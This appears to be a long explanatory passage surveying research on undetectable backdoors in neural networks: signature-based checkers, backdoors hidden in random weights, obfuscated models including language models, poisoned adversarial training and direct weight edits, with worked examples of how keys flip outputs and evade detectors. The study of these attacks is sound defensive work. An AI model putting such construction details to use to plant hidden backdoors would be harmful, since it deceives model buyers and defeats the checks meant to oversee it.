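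Some signatures are too long to fit in small pictures. Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, or more than 19,000 bits, while a CIFAR-10 picture has room for only about 12,500 bits with a budget of 8/255. The signature fits in a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, but extracting and checking it took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture. A buyer who timed the model might notice the delay, since the definition of black-box undetectability covers the model's answers but not how long they take.

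The need for room in the input also limits the loan fraud. If only the last two digits of the requested amount can change without arousing suspicion, there are just 100 versions of each application, and the bank can try them all. A 512-bit signature would take about 154 decimal digits. The construction is a greater threat to models that classify pictures, recordings or long documents than to one that processes a short form, unless the form includes attachments or free text.

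### The effect on adversarial training

If a dishonest provider added such a checker to the record CIFAR-10 model, the model's accuracy on unaltered images and its AutoAttack score would stay the same. But its true robust accuracy would be zero, because the key-holder could make it misclassify every test image by changing each value by at most 1/255.

Gradient attacks would miss the planted examples. The checker rejects almost every input, and a small change to a rejected input nearly always leads to another rejection, so the gradient doesn't show where a valid signature lies. The 2018 defences that obscured their gradients also hindered these attacks, but Athalye and colleagues broke most of them by replacing the step that obscured the gradient with a smooth one. That would not work here, because even an attacker who knew exactly how the checker worked would have to break the signature scheme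 to find a valid signature efficiently.

Checking for the usual signs of an obscured gradient would not help either, because the model gives the same output as the honest one on every input a tester can construct. Many-step attacks therefore still beat one-step attacks, and larger budgets still make attacks more successful. The checker also complies with the RobustBench rules on model behaviour, because it leaves the original network's gradients in place, gives the same answer each time and runs no optimisation loop.

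Better training does not help, because the construction adds a checker to whatever classifier h the training method returns, without using h's internals. The theorem therefore holds for every efficient training method, including future ones and any whose classifiers would otherwise have no adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to certifying the robustness of a given classifier.

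The theorem limits what a buyer can learn by attacking a model from an untrusted provider. The attacks would fail whether the model was robust or had an adversarial example hidden behind every input, so their failure does not tell the buyer which is true. Researchers who attack a model they trained honestly can still treat a failed attack as some evidence that adversarial examples are rare, because nobody has hidden any. The theorem therefore does not weaken adversarial training for people who train their own models.

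### How much power the key gives

Bogdanov and colleagues object that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether outsiders can find equally good adversarial examples without the key. If they can, the backdoor gives its owner little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that outsiders cannot do this with their own backdoor, but it produces invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a large change to the input barely changes the output.

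For the signature backdoor, the answer depends on the honest model it is added to. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so anyone with its weights can fool it on every image without the backdoor key. The key makes the attack easier because its holder does not need the weights or any queries, can choose the model's output in advance, and succeeds with one short calculation.

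Under AutoAttack, the record model misclassifies about 26% of test images, whereas the key works on all of them. Adversarial training therefore makes the key more valuable, because it removes attacks that others could use. A high robustness score may also persuade a buyer to use the model where attacks are likely, which gives the key-holder more opportunities.

### Is a model robust if only one party can fool it?

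Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, had already used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier. Their method works on any classifier that is usually right but easy to attack. It attaches a signature to each input, which the new classifier checks first. If the signature is valid, the classifier answers as before; otherwise, it reports tampering. An attacker who changes the input needs a new matching signature, which no efficient attacker can produce. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible signature.

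With a single pair of keys for the whole task, the learner would have to receive the verification key as well as the training examples, which the usual definition of learning does not allow. Garg and colleagues therefore gave every input its own pair of keys and attached the verification key to the input. To stop an attacker from replacing that key, they stored it in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to keep the key readable after an attacker changes a fixed share of the code's bits. Replacing the key would take more changes than the attacker's budget allows.

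They also built a task in which the classifier must always answer. Inputs labelled 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs labelled 0 contain many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An efficient attacker cannot invalidate every valid copy within the budget or forge a valid signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one and make the classifier answer 1 on any input labelled 0, so the classifier is wrong on half of all inputs.

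Both tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues left open whether the idea can work for natural tasks such as recognising photographs. They proved that some hardness assumption is unavoidable. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task whose examples are easy to generate, someone can generate logic puzzles that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve.

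These results suggest a different definition of robustness, in which an adversarial example matters only if an attacker can find it. Under the usual definition, any adversarial example that exists counts, so the signature-backdoored model has a robust accuracy of zero. Against efficient attackers without the key, it is as robust as the honest model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoor can serve as an example of a model whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find.

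That does not reassure a bank that distrusts its provider. Garg and colleagues define robustness through a game in which an honest party trains the classifier before the attacker arrives. Snoogle trains the model, so the game does not account for its advantage. They also apply the definition to a fixed classifier, asking how often the best attack program of reasonable size can fool it. One such program contains the signing key and fools the model Snoogle delivered every time. Garg and colleagues' own tasks avoid this because every input has fresh keys, so no program can contain them all in advance. Even there, whoever generates the signed inputs could keep the signing keys and use them to alter the inputs later.

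Whether the hidden examples count as a failure therefore depends on the threat model. A borrower without the key gains nothing from them, so they don't harm a bank that worries only about such borrowers. But if the attackers include the provider, its customers, or anyone who might steal the key, they can fool the bank's model at will.

### What a reader of the weights would see

Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone who inspects the network. In a straightforward version, the checker is a second branch that reads the input, carries out exact logical operations and can override the classifier's answer. Training does not normally produce such a branch. A buyer who recognised it could remove it and keep the original classifier without knowing the signing key.

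The undetectability proof is thus most relevant to a buyer who receives the model and runs it without examining it. It also covers a buyer who can only query the model on the provider's servers, but there the provider could more simply change any answer without a backdoor.

The backdoor may be hard to find by inspecting the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to fit some signature schemes, based on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), into four layers, so the backdoor adds no depth to a network that already has at least that many. The result would look more like an ordinary trained network than a general-purpose checker does, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* hides the checker with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that reading it reveals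 as little as possible about how it works. For a narrower class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues removed the checker altogether and hid the backdoor in the random numbers that the provider draws at the start of training.

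## Can the backdoor stay hidden from someone who has all the weights?

A provider can hide a backdoor from a buyer who reads every weight, but the proofs so far cover only restricted kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first such construction in 2022. In it, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Later work showed that outsiders can fool that network without the backdoor key, so a hidden backdoor does not necessarily give its owner any advantage.

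### Random Fourier features

The construction uses random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights keep their random starting values. For each hidden unit i, the trainer draws a vector of weights gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate, and a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. Given an input x, the unit outputs the feature

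φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The trainer then learns one output weight wᵢ for each feature, and the classifier outputs the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). The trainer can learn these weights with any method for training linear classifiers, including methods designed for robustness.

A dishonest provider first picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key. It then draws hidden weights for which gᵢ·k is almost exactly a whole number plus a half, such as 7.5 or −2.5, and does everything else as agreed. To change the answer on x, the key-holder submits x + k. A cosine changes sign when it moves on by half a cycle, so each feature becomes

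cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ + gᵢ·k)) ≈ −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Suppose a network has two hidden units with output weights 0.6 and 0.8, and gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 for the first unit and 0.3 for the second. The features are 0.81 and −0.31, and their weighted sum is about 0.24, so the answer is +1. If gᵢ·k is 7.5 for the first unit and −2.5 for the second, adding the key changes the two values to 7.6 and −2.2. Both features change sign, to −0.81 and 0.31, so the weighted sum becomes about −0.24 and the answer becomes −1.

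Every feature flips, so the total changes sign whatever the output weights are, and training those weights robustly gives no protection. The products gᵢ·k differ from the exact half by a tiny amount, so the proof works only if the total is never extremely close to zero on a valid input. An ordinary attack would easily flip the answer on an input that close to the boundary anyway.

### What a detector would have to solve

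The buyer can read the hidden weights, so they have to pass for ordinary Gaussian numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the weights do if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard. In CLWE, a solver receives many pairs (y, t), where y is a Gaussian vector with d coordinates and t is a number between 0 and 1. The solver has to decide whether every t is a fresh random number or every t is the fractional part of y·k plus a little noise, where k is a secret vector that stays the same for all the pairs.

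Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient solver would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice, provided k is at least 2√d long and the noise is not too small. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on that belief.

Next, we keep only the pairs in which t is close to 1/2. If there is a secret vector k, every remaining vector y has y·k close to a whole number plus a half, as the backdoor requires. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the vectors lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of k. The vectors look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud to anyone who does not know that direction.

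Suppose a buyer had an efficient test for the backdoor. Someone given vectors that were either Gaussian or pancakes could use them as hidden weights, finish the training himself and run the test on the resulting network. Gaussian vectors would produce a clean network and pancakes a backdoored one, so he could use the test result to identify the vectors, which would solve CLWE. The argument still holds if the buyer also has the training data and the random numbers the provider used.

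Many existing backdoor detectors look for a direction in which a network's internal signals vary unusually. They fail here because the variance along k is almost normal. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the layers by trying every direction, so this kind of hiding works only against testers with limited computing power.

A key of length 2√d would change an input a lot, so Goldwasser and colleagues confined the layers to a random subset of r coordinates and drew the other weights from an ordinary Gaussian. The key then changes only r coordinates and has length 2√r. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, an r near √3,072 would mean changing about 55 of them. But the difficulty of detection then depends on r, so the provider cannot make r very small.

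### The version for ReLU networks

A second construction uses ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network averages the outputs of its hidden units and returns "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The provider draws the hidden weights from a Gaussian with slightly more variance in one secret direction v, which involves only a few coordinates. Adding a multiple λ of v to an input makes the weighted sums vary more across units. Because negative sums count as zero, this wider spread raises the average past the threshold.

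For an input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. If the variance along v is 2 instead of 1, and the input has no component along v, adding 2v triples the average to about 1.20. This backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes".

Finding v is an instance of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction with extra variance and few nonzero coordinates. The proof that this is hard assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can find a modest group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers applied a related idea to pre-trained image classifiers in May 2026.

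Both constructions have a single hidden layer that stays fixed during training. In most practical networks, training adjusts every layer, which could destroy a pattern planted in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues described their result as a proof of concept and left open whether such a pattern could survive.

The key is also easy to steal. The altered input is x + k, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover k by subtraction and use it on any other input.

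### Does the key give its holder any advantage?

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with a more basic objection. In the Fourier construction, even someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The honest network was therefore not robust either. If the outsiders' attack worked only on backdoored networks, running it would be an efficient way to tell them from honest ones, and the proof rules that out. Goldwasser and colleagues had acknowledged that networks with random features can have natural adversarial examples.

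Bogdanov and colleagues do not describe the attack, but the length of the key suggests why one exists. A hidden unit's cosine completes a full cycle when gᵢ·x changes by 1. Changing x by a vector of length 1 in a random direction moves gᵢ·x by roughly 1, and by a different amount for each unit, which is enough to scramble the features. The key has length 2√r, which is at least twice the length of that random change and usually far more.

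The ReLU version has a similar weakness. In the example above, the key-holder made a change of length 2 and tripled the average feature. Someone without the key can triple every feature by multiplying the input by 3, which is also a change of length 2. The key-holder's advantage is that he has to alter only a few coordinates.

These two constructions therefore do not show that a provider can hide a backdoor in the weights of an otherwise robust network, the kind a buyer of an adversarially trained model is paying for.

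### Obfuscating the whole model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers any training method, including adversarial training, as long as the provider obfuscates the model afterwards. Its backdoors are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, so seeing the key in use does not help outsiders exploit the backdoor themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues had asked whether natural training methods could allow both properties at once.

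The main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, it guarantees that no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that obfuscating a backdoored model would not be enough. A backdoored model and the honest one give different answers on signed inputs, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The 2024 construction also requires obfuscating the honest model, so the comparison is between two obfuscated models.

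The threat is limited because, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the honest models have to contain obfuscated logical circuits, which ordinary training does not produce. A buyer who ordered a normal image classifier could refuse such a model. The researchers also describe the method as far from practical because the obfuscation is so inefficient.

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Text has no low-order bits to hide a signature in, so they drew on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content.

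### A backdoor in the first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. Their networks have to satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers. It has fewer outputs than inputs and stays fixed during training.
2. The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two signals only by limited factors. Functions with this property are called bi-Lipschitz.
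3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has some precedent. Random matrices like A are a common way to shorten data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Researchers often limit how much a network can stretch distances to make it more robust, and digital data is always discrete. However, the second constraint rules out most ordinary classifiers, because no later layer may reduce the number of signals, and a classifier usually ends by reducing hundreds of them to a few label scores.

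Let n be the number of inputs and m the number of outputs of the first layer. The provider picks a secret vector z, each of whose n coordinates is +1 or −1 at random, and then builds A so that Az is almost zero. It constructs each row in three steps:

1. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector g.
2. Draw a tiny target value b.
3. Replace g by g − ((g·z − b)/n)z.

The product of the new row with z is b, because z·z = n. For example, let z = (1, −1, 1, 1), g = (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8) and b = 0. Then g·z = −0.2, and the provider adds 0.05z to get the row (0.55, 1.15, −0.25, 0.85). Its product with z is 0, and each weight has moved by only 0.05. In a layer with more inputs, each weight moves less.

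The provider then trains the rest of the network honestly. To use the backdoor, the key-holder replaces x with x + z. The first layer gives A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, and since the later layers cannot amplify the small difference much, the final output barely changes.

### Why the examples are invariance-based

Adding the planted vector z to an input hardly changes the network's output, whereas Snoogle needs a change that reverses a loan decision. The backdoor therefore gives invariance-based adversarial examples. Adding z moves each coordinate by only 1, but the total change has length √n, which is 28 for a picture with 784 pixels. This typically moves the output of a normal layer with 256 outputs by about 450, but hardly moves the output of a layer in which z was planted.

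The key-holder can also add a multiple of z. Adding 40z shifts every pixel by 40 grey levels, which people can easily see, but A(40z) = 40Az is still very small. A system that detects altered pictures by comparing the network's outputs would miss the change. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that such examples could cause false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems.

This gives the key-holder less freedom than the signature backdoor, because he can hide a particular pattern from the model but cannot choose the model's answer. The result would not count as a failure in an ordinary robustness test. As with the Fourier key, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover z.

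### How well the weights hide it

The Fourier and ReLU backdoors are hidden only from efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability, which limits every test, however much computing power it uses. They bounded the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest possible gap between a test's alarm rate on backdoored models and its false alarm rate on honest ones. For large layers, the distance is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so it shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more.

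The backdoor can be hidden this well because an honestly generated matrix also has vectors like z. There are 2ⁿ vectors of n signs, and for a typical Gaussian matrix A, some of them make Az as small as around √n/2^(n/m). These vectors are extremely hard to find, but the provider avoids the search by choosing z first and building the matrix around it.

This procedure slightly favours matrices with more of these vectors. If two matrices are equally likely under honest training, but one has two million such vectors and the other has one million, the provider is twice as likely to produce the first. Most of the proof shows that the number of these vectors varies little from one Gaussian matrix to another, so the bias is small.

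A simple test can detect the backdoor slightly better than chance. In an honest layer with m outputs and n inputs, the squared weights sum to mn on average. Planting the backdoor removes almost all of each row's component along z, which lowers the average sum by about m. For a layer with 256 outputs and 784 inputs, the average sum falls by about 256 from about 200,700, while chance variation has a standard deviation of about 630. A buyer who set the threshold halfway between the two averages would flag about 58% of backdoored layers and 42% of honest ones.

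That is weak evidence about a single model, and a provider who expected the test could pass it by slightly scaling up all the weights. But the gap is larger than cryptographers usually accept. The Fourier construction makes the advantage of any efficient test negligible, whereas here it falls only as fast as √(m/n).

### How strong the backdoor is

To compare the key-holder with outsiders, Bogdanov and colleagues defined the strength of a backdoor as

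(smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z).

The outsider may choose any two different inputs, while the key has to work on every input. A strength above 1 means that the key-holder can produce closer matches than any efficient outsider. Ignoring constants and the effect of later layers, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

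2^(n/m) / √(nm).

Because the first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, an outsider can use basic linear algebra to find an input change that the layer cancels exactly. The third constraint matters because this change generally has fractional coordinates, while pixel values are whole numbers, and rounding the coordinates spoils the cancellation.

The proof starts by supposing that an outsider finds two different inputs with almost the same final output. The later layers can shrink distances only by a limited factor, so the first layer's outputs for the two inputs must also be almost the same. The difference between the inputs is then a whole-number vector that A maps to nearly zero. Earlier work showed that finding such vectors is as hard as the lattice problems behind the Fourier construction.

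Later layers weaken the guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative signals by a small slope, commonly 0.01, where an ordinary ReLU would output zero. With that slope, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100, but the exponential term still dominates if n is large enough compared with m.

The definition also measures only the distance between outputs and ignores the size of the change to the input. Outsiders look less helpless if that size is taken into account. In the layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, an unrelated change of about 50 grey levels per pixel would move the output by around 22,000. An outsider could calculate a change of that size that the layer cancels, round it to whole numbers, and move the output by only about 130. Outsiders can therefore also make a large change that the layer mostly ignores, but they cannot get the near-perfect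 match that the key gives. Bogdanov and colleagues note that adjusting for the size of the change lowers the strength by at most a factor of about B√n, where B is the largest allowed input value. That factor is small compared with an exponential advantage, but it can matter a great deal in a small network.

An honest provider could use the same secret to prove that it trained a model by revealing z. Anyone could then check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could efficiently find such a vector. This proof works only once because it makes z public, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead prove that it knows z without disclosing it.

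### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

To show that their constraints allow useful networks, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar pictures, rather than ten label scores, which would have broken the second constraint. A linear classifier using these embeddings labelled about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

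They then added a scaled-up copy of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding stayed much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's did. To leave room for the change, they had first made the pictures greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%.

The theorems guarantee very little for a network of this size. The first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) is 0.57. If the true distance were that large, the best test could be right almost 79% of the time on an equal mix of honest and backdoored models. Ignoring constants and later layers, the guaranteed strength is about 0.02, well below the 1 at which the key becomes useful. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave precise estimates for particular network sizes to future work.

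Stronger compression would help on both counts. If the first layer reduced the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture to 1,000, √(m/n) would be about 0.08 and 2^(n/m) would be about 10⁴⁵. The July 2026 experiments do not show how accurate such a network would be.

### Searching for the planted vector

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the key's advantage on single layers with 100 inputs. They planted a vector in each layer, then used three methods to search for any other vector, with coordinates −1, 0 or 1, that the layer maps close to zero. One method picked the input with the smallest weights. The other two came from earlier research, and one of them rounded an exact solution from linear algebra. The table gives the length of the layer's output, where smaller is better for the attacker.

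| Outputs of the layer | Planted vector | Best search result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The planted vector did 200 million to 400 million times better than the best search. Allowing larger whole numbers would probably improve an outsider's result by at most a factor of B, or about 128 for pictures, so the planted vector would still be more than a million times better.

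Bogdanov and colleagues also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. LLL can recover the planted vector if the provider makes Az too small, which limits how strong the backdoor can be. In tests with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the planted values stayed above a certain size. They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail in larger layers.

These experiments planted far smaller values than the proof of statistical undetectability allows. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the proof covers values of Az down to roughly √n/2^(n/m), or about 0.01. An honest layer would almost certainly have no sign vector that brings Az near 10⁻¹⁰, so a tester with unlimited computing power could expose the backdoor by trying every sign vector. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored layer with 30 outputs, but that is only one test. Bogdanov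 and colleagues think it plausible that every test able to detect such small planted values would take too long to run, but they have not proved it.

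## What has been shown on networks of the kind people use?

Several well-known detectors usually miss backdoors that researchers have planted in standard image classifiers. There is less evidence about adversarially trained models. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in them with some triggers, but the two papers that bring cryptographic backdoors closest to practice tested only ordinarily trained networks.

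### Poisoned data under adversarial training

An honest provider may run adversarial training on poisoned data. In the most common attack, the poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained network then assigns that class to any image with the trigger.

Adversarial training should block a trigger that fits within the perturbation budget, because a network that keeps its answer under every allowed change also keeps it when the trigger appears. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 100% of the time after ordinary training and 0% of the time after PGD training. The PGD-trained network's error on its training data rose from 2% without poison to 7%. This increase equals the poisoned share, as one would expect if the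 network had not learned the false labels. Even with the most poison, the trigger worked only 5% of the time. The robust loss on the training data rose from 0.09 to 0.41 as the amount of poison increased, so a provider that monitors this loss may notice a problem.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite, that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Their experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, wrote that these experiments "partly support the finding".

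The NeurIPS meta-review, which sums up the reviewers' discussion, offered the narrower reading that robust networks tend to pick up class-consistent triggers more readily because they rely on different features from ordinary networks. A poisoner makes a trigger class-consistent by adding it only to images that already belong to the target class. Every label is then correct, so the poison doesn't conflict with the rest of the data. Adversarial training also steers a network away from faint patterns that an attack could erase and towards features that survive the attack, such as a conspicuous trigger.

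The type of perturbation used in training matters too. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that few earlier studies had stopped backdoors with adversarial training. Training on spatial adversarial examples, which shift parts of the picture slightly instead of changing its colours, gave notable protection against the common patch triggers. The journal version concluded that both the type and the budget of the perturbations are important, and that the usual perturbations work only against certain triggers. This fits how the budgets are defined, because a patch that changes a few pixels completely lies far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard PGD training therefore never teaches the network to ignore it.

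A provider that actually runs adversarial training therefore gets some protection from faint triggers with false labels, but can't assume protection from other triggers. A good AutoAttack score would not establish that wider protection, because AutoAttack searches only within the perturbation budget.

### Poison that removes robustness

An attacker who poisons the training data may want to weaken the model without planting a trigger. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) showed that altered training data can make adversarially trained models less robust.

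The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. With a budget of 0.06, adversarial training normally favours the one strong feature, because the attack can reverse the 10,000 weak ones, whose average is only 0.03. If a poisoner shifts every weak feature in the training data by 0.06 towards the correct label, the average rises to 0.09. The attack used in training can then lower it only to 0.03, where the weak features together still give the right answer more than 99% of the time, so adversarial training now favours them. On clean test data, the same attack lowers the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and robust accuracy falls below 1%.

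The provider's records would look excellent, with more than 99% accuracy under attack on the training data. In this example, doubling the training budget to 0.12 would restore the preference for the strong feature, but the provider would have to know to do this. A buyer is more likely to notice this damage than a hidden trigger, because exploiting the weakness requires no key and standard attacks on clean, held-out data can reveal it.

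### Backdoors written into the weights

A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor without poisoned data by editing the weights directly. In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built "handcrafted" backdoors by changing a network's weights to create a path from the trigger to the chosen output. Later work achieved a similar effect by adjusting one neuron in each layer. These attacks evaded particular defences, but nobody had proved that other tests would fail to detect them.

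Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (May 2026) tried to supply such a proof for pre-trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their attack changes only the fully connected layers, the final layers that turn the network's internal description of a picture into label scores. It adds a component along a secret direction to some of these layers' weights and hides it with random noise. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the internal description along the same direction, which raises the score of the attacker's chosen label.

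They tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Network and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
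| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ViT, SVHN | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ConvNet, GTSRB | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| ViT, GTSRB | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack worked best on the ViT, which lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy. The success rate on traffic signs varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

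Choudhary and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning, training the final layers a little longer on a few hundred clean images. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but the rate stayed above 99% for the ConvNet and the ViT on CIFAR-10. Accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the backdoor survived, so a buyer could easily take the recovery as a sign that the model was clean.

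### What the proof compares

Goldwasser and colleagues could compare their backdoored weights with fresh Gaussian numbers, because an honest provider would have drawn its weights from the same Gaussian distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so Choudhary and colleagues made their own reference by adding the same kind of random noise to the same weights of the clean model, but with no secret direction.

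Their argument has two steps. First, the noisy reference gave the same label as the original model on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, so a fair detector should pass it. Second, they proved that if sparse PCA is hard and the layers are wide enough, no efficient test can reliably tell the backdoored model from this reference, so a fair detector would have to pass the backdoored model too. The guarantee is weaker than for the signature backdoor, because a test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers widen but need not become negligible.

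In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also from May 2026, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues object that training would not naturally produce the noisy reference model. An honest provider has no reason to add the noise, so a buyer who can recognise it can reject every model that contains it, backdoored or not, just as he could refuse an obfuscated model.

There is also a large gap between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem requires the secret component to be weak compared with the noise. Write θ for the variance of the secret component divided by the variance of the noise in one coordinate. Then θ has to stay well below

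k√(log d / m),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer, k is the number of nonzero coordinates in the secret direction, and m is the number of weight columns that the attack changes. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and m is 10, which gives a limit of about 17 if constants are ignored. The values that Choudhary and colleagues report for θ are 419 to 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600.

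At the lower end of that range, the secret component in a changed column is typically about four times as long as the noise that should hide it. Someone with the original weights could subtract them from the delivered ones and find that most of the differences lie close to a single line, yet the proof is supposed to hold even against such a tester. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the ratio θ/k does not grow systematically with layer width, which is compatible with a theorem about ever wider layers. But they tested only three widths, and the lack of systematic growth does not make the backdoor hard to find at any of them.

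A drop in accuracy can also reveal the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 reference was 86.8% accurate and the backdoored version 78.3%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often detect this backdoor by testing the model on a few hundred labelled images. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, the difference was only 0.2 points, which is much harder to detect.

The theorem covers weak signals in very wide layers, but the high success rates come from much stronger signals in layers of ordinary width. The experiments do not show whether a signal weak enough for the theorem would still produce a useful backdoor.

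### Directions the network has already learned

Training a network to tell ships from trucks creates a direction in its latent space, the space of its internal signals, that separates the two. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens the final layer's response along a sparse version of that direction. A trigger then pushes pictures of one chosen class across the boundary into another.

They tested ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images: BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and PathMNIST (tissue samples). For each network and data set they tried two pairs of classes, with ten runs per pair. The trigger changed the label as intended in 85% to 100% of cases. They applied the trigger to the clean network too, to measure how much the backdoor adds. The table gives six of the 16 results.

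| Network and change of label | Success on clean model | Success on backdoored model | Overall accuracy, clean to backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% to 91% |
| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% to 89% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 93% to 87% |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% to 99% |
| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% to 94% |
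| ViT, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 94% to 94% |

In the blood-cell example, almost all of the effect comes from the change to the weights. In the last two rows, the trigger works mostly as an ordinary adversarial example, and the backdoor adds little. Eggen and colleagues' description of the accuracy loss as negligible is fair for most of the ViT results, but ResNet-18 lost five to nine points in four of its eight cases.

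A stronger planted signal raises the success rate but can reduce accuracy. In one blood-cell test, the weakest signal gave a 24% success rate and 98.2% accuracy. A signal ten times as strong gave 97% success at the same accuracy. Another tenfold increase raised success to 100% but reduced accuracy to 80.7%.

Here the claim of undetectability is only a conjecture. The sparse PCA proof does not apply, because the planted direction is not random and the backdoored weights must be compared with those from honest training, whose distribution is unknown. A tester could estimate the direction by looking for the boundary between two classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that the backdoor would still be hard to find for some choices of signal strength and layer size, though they do not know which, because trained weights already contain strong directions that look much like a planted one. They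 also assume that the buyer has no clean copy of the model and cannot train one for comparison.

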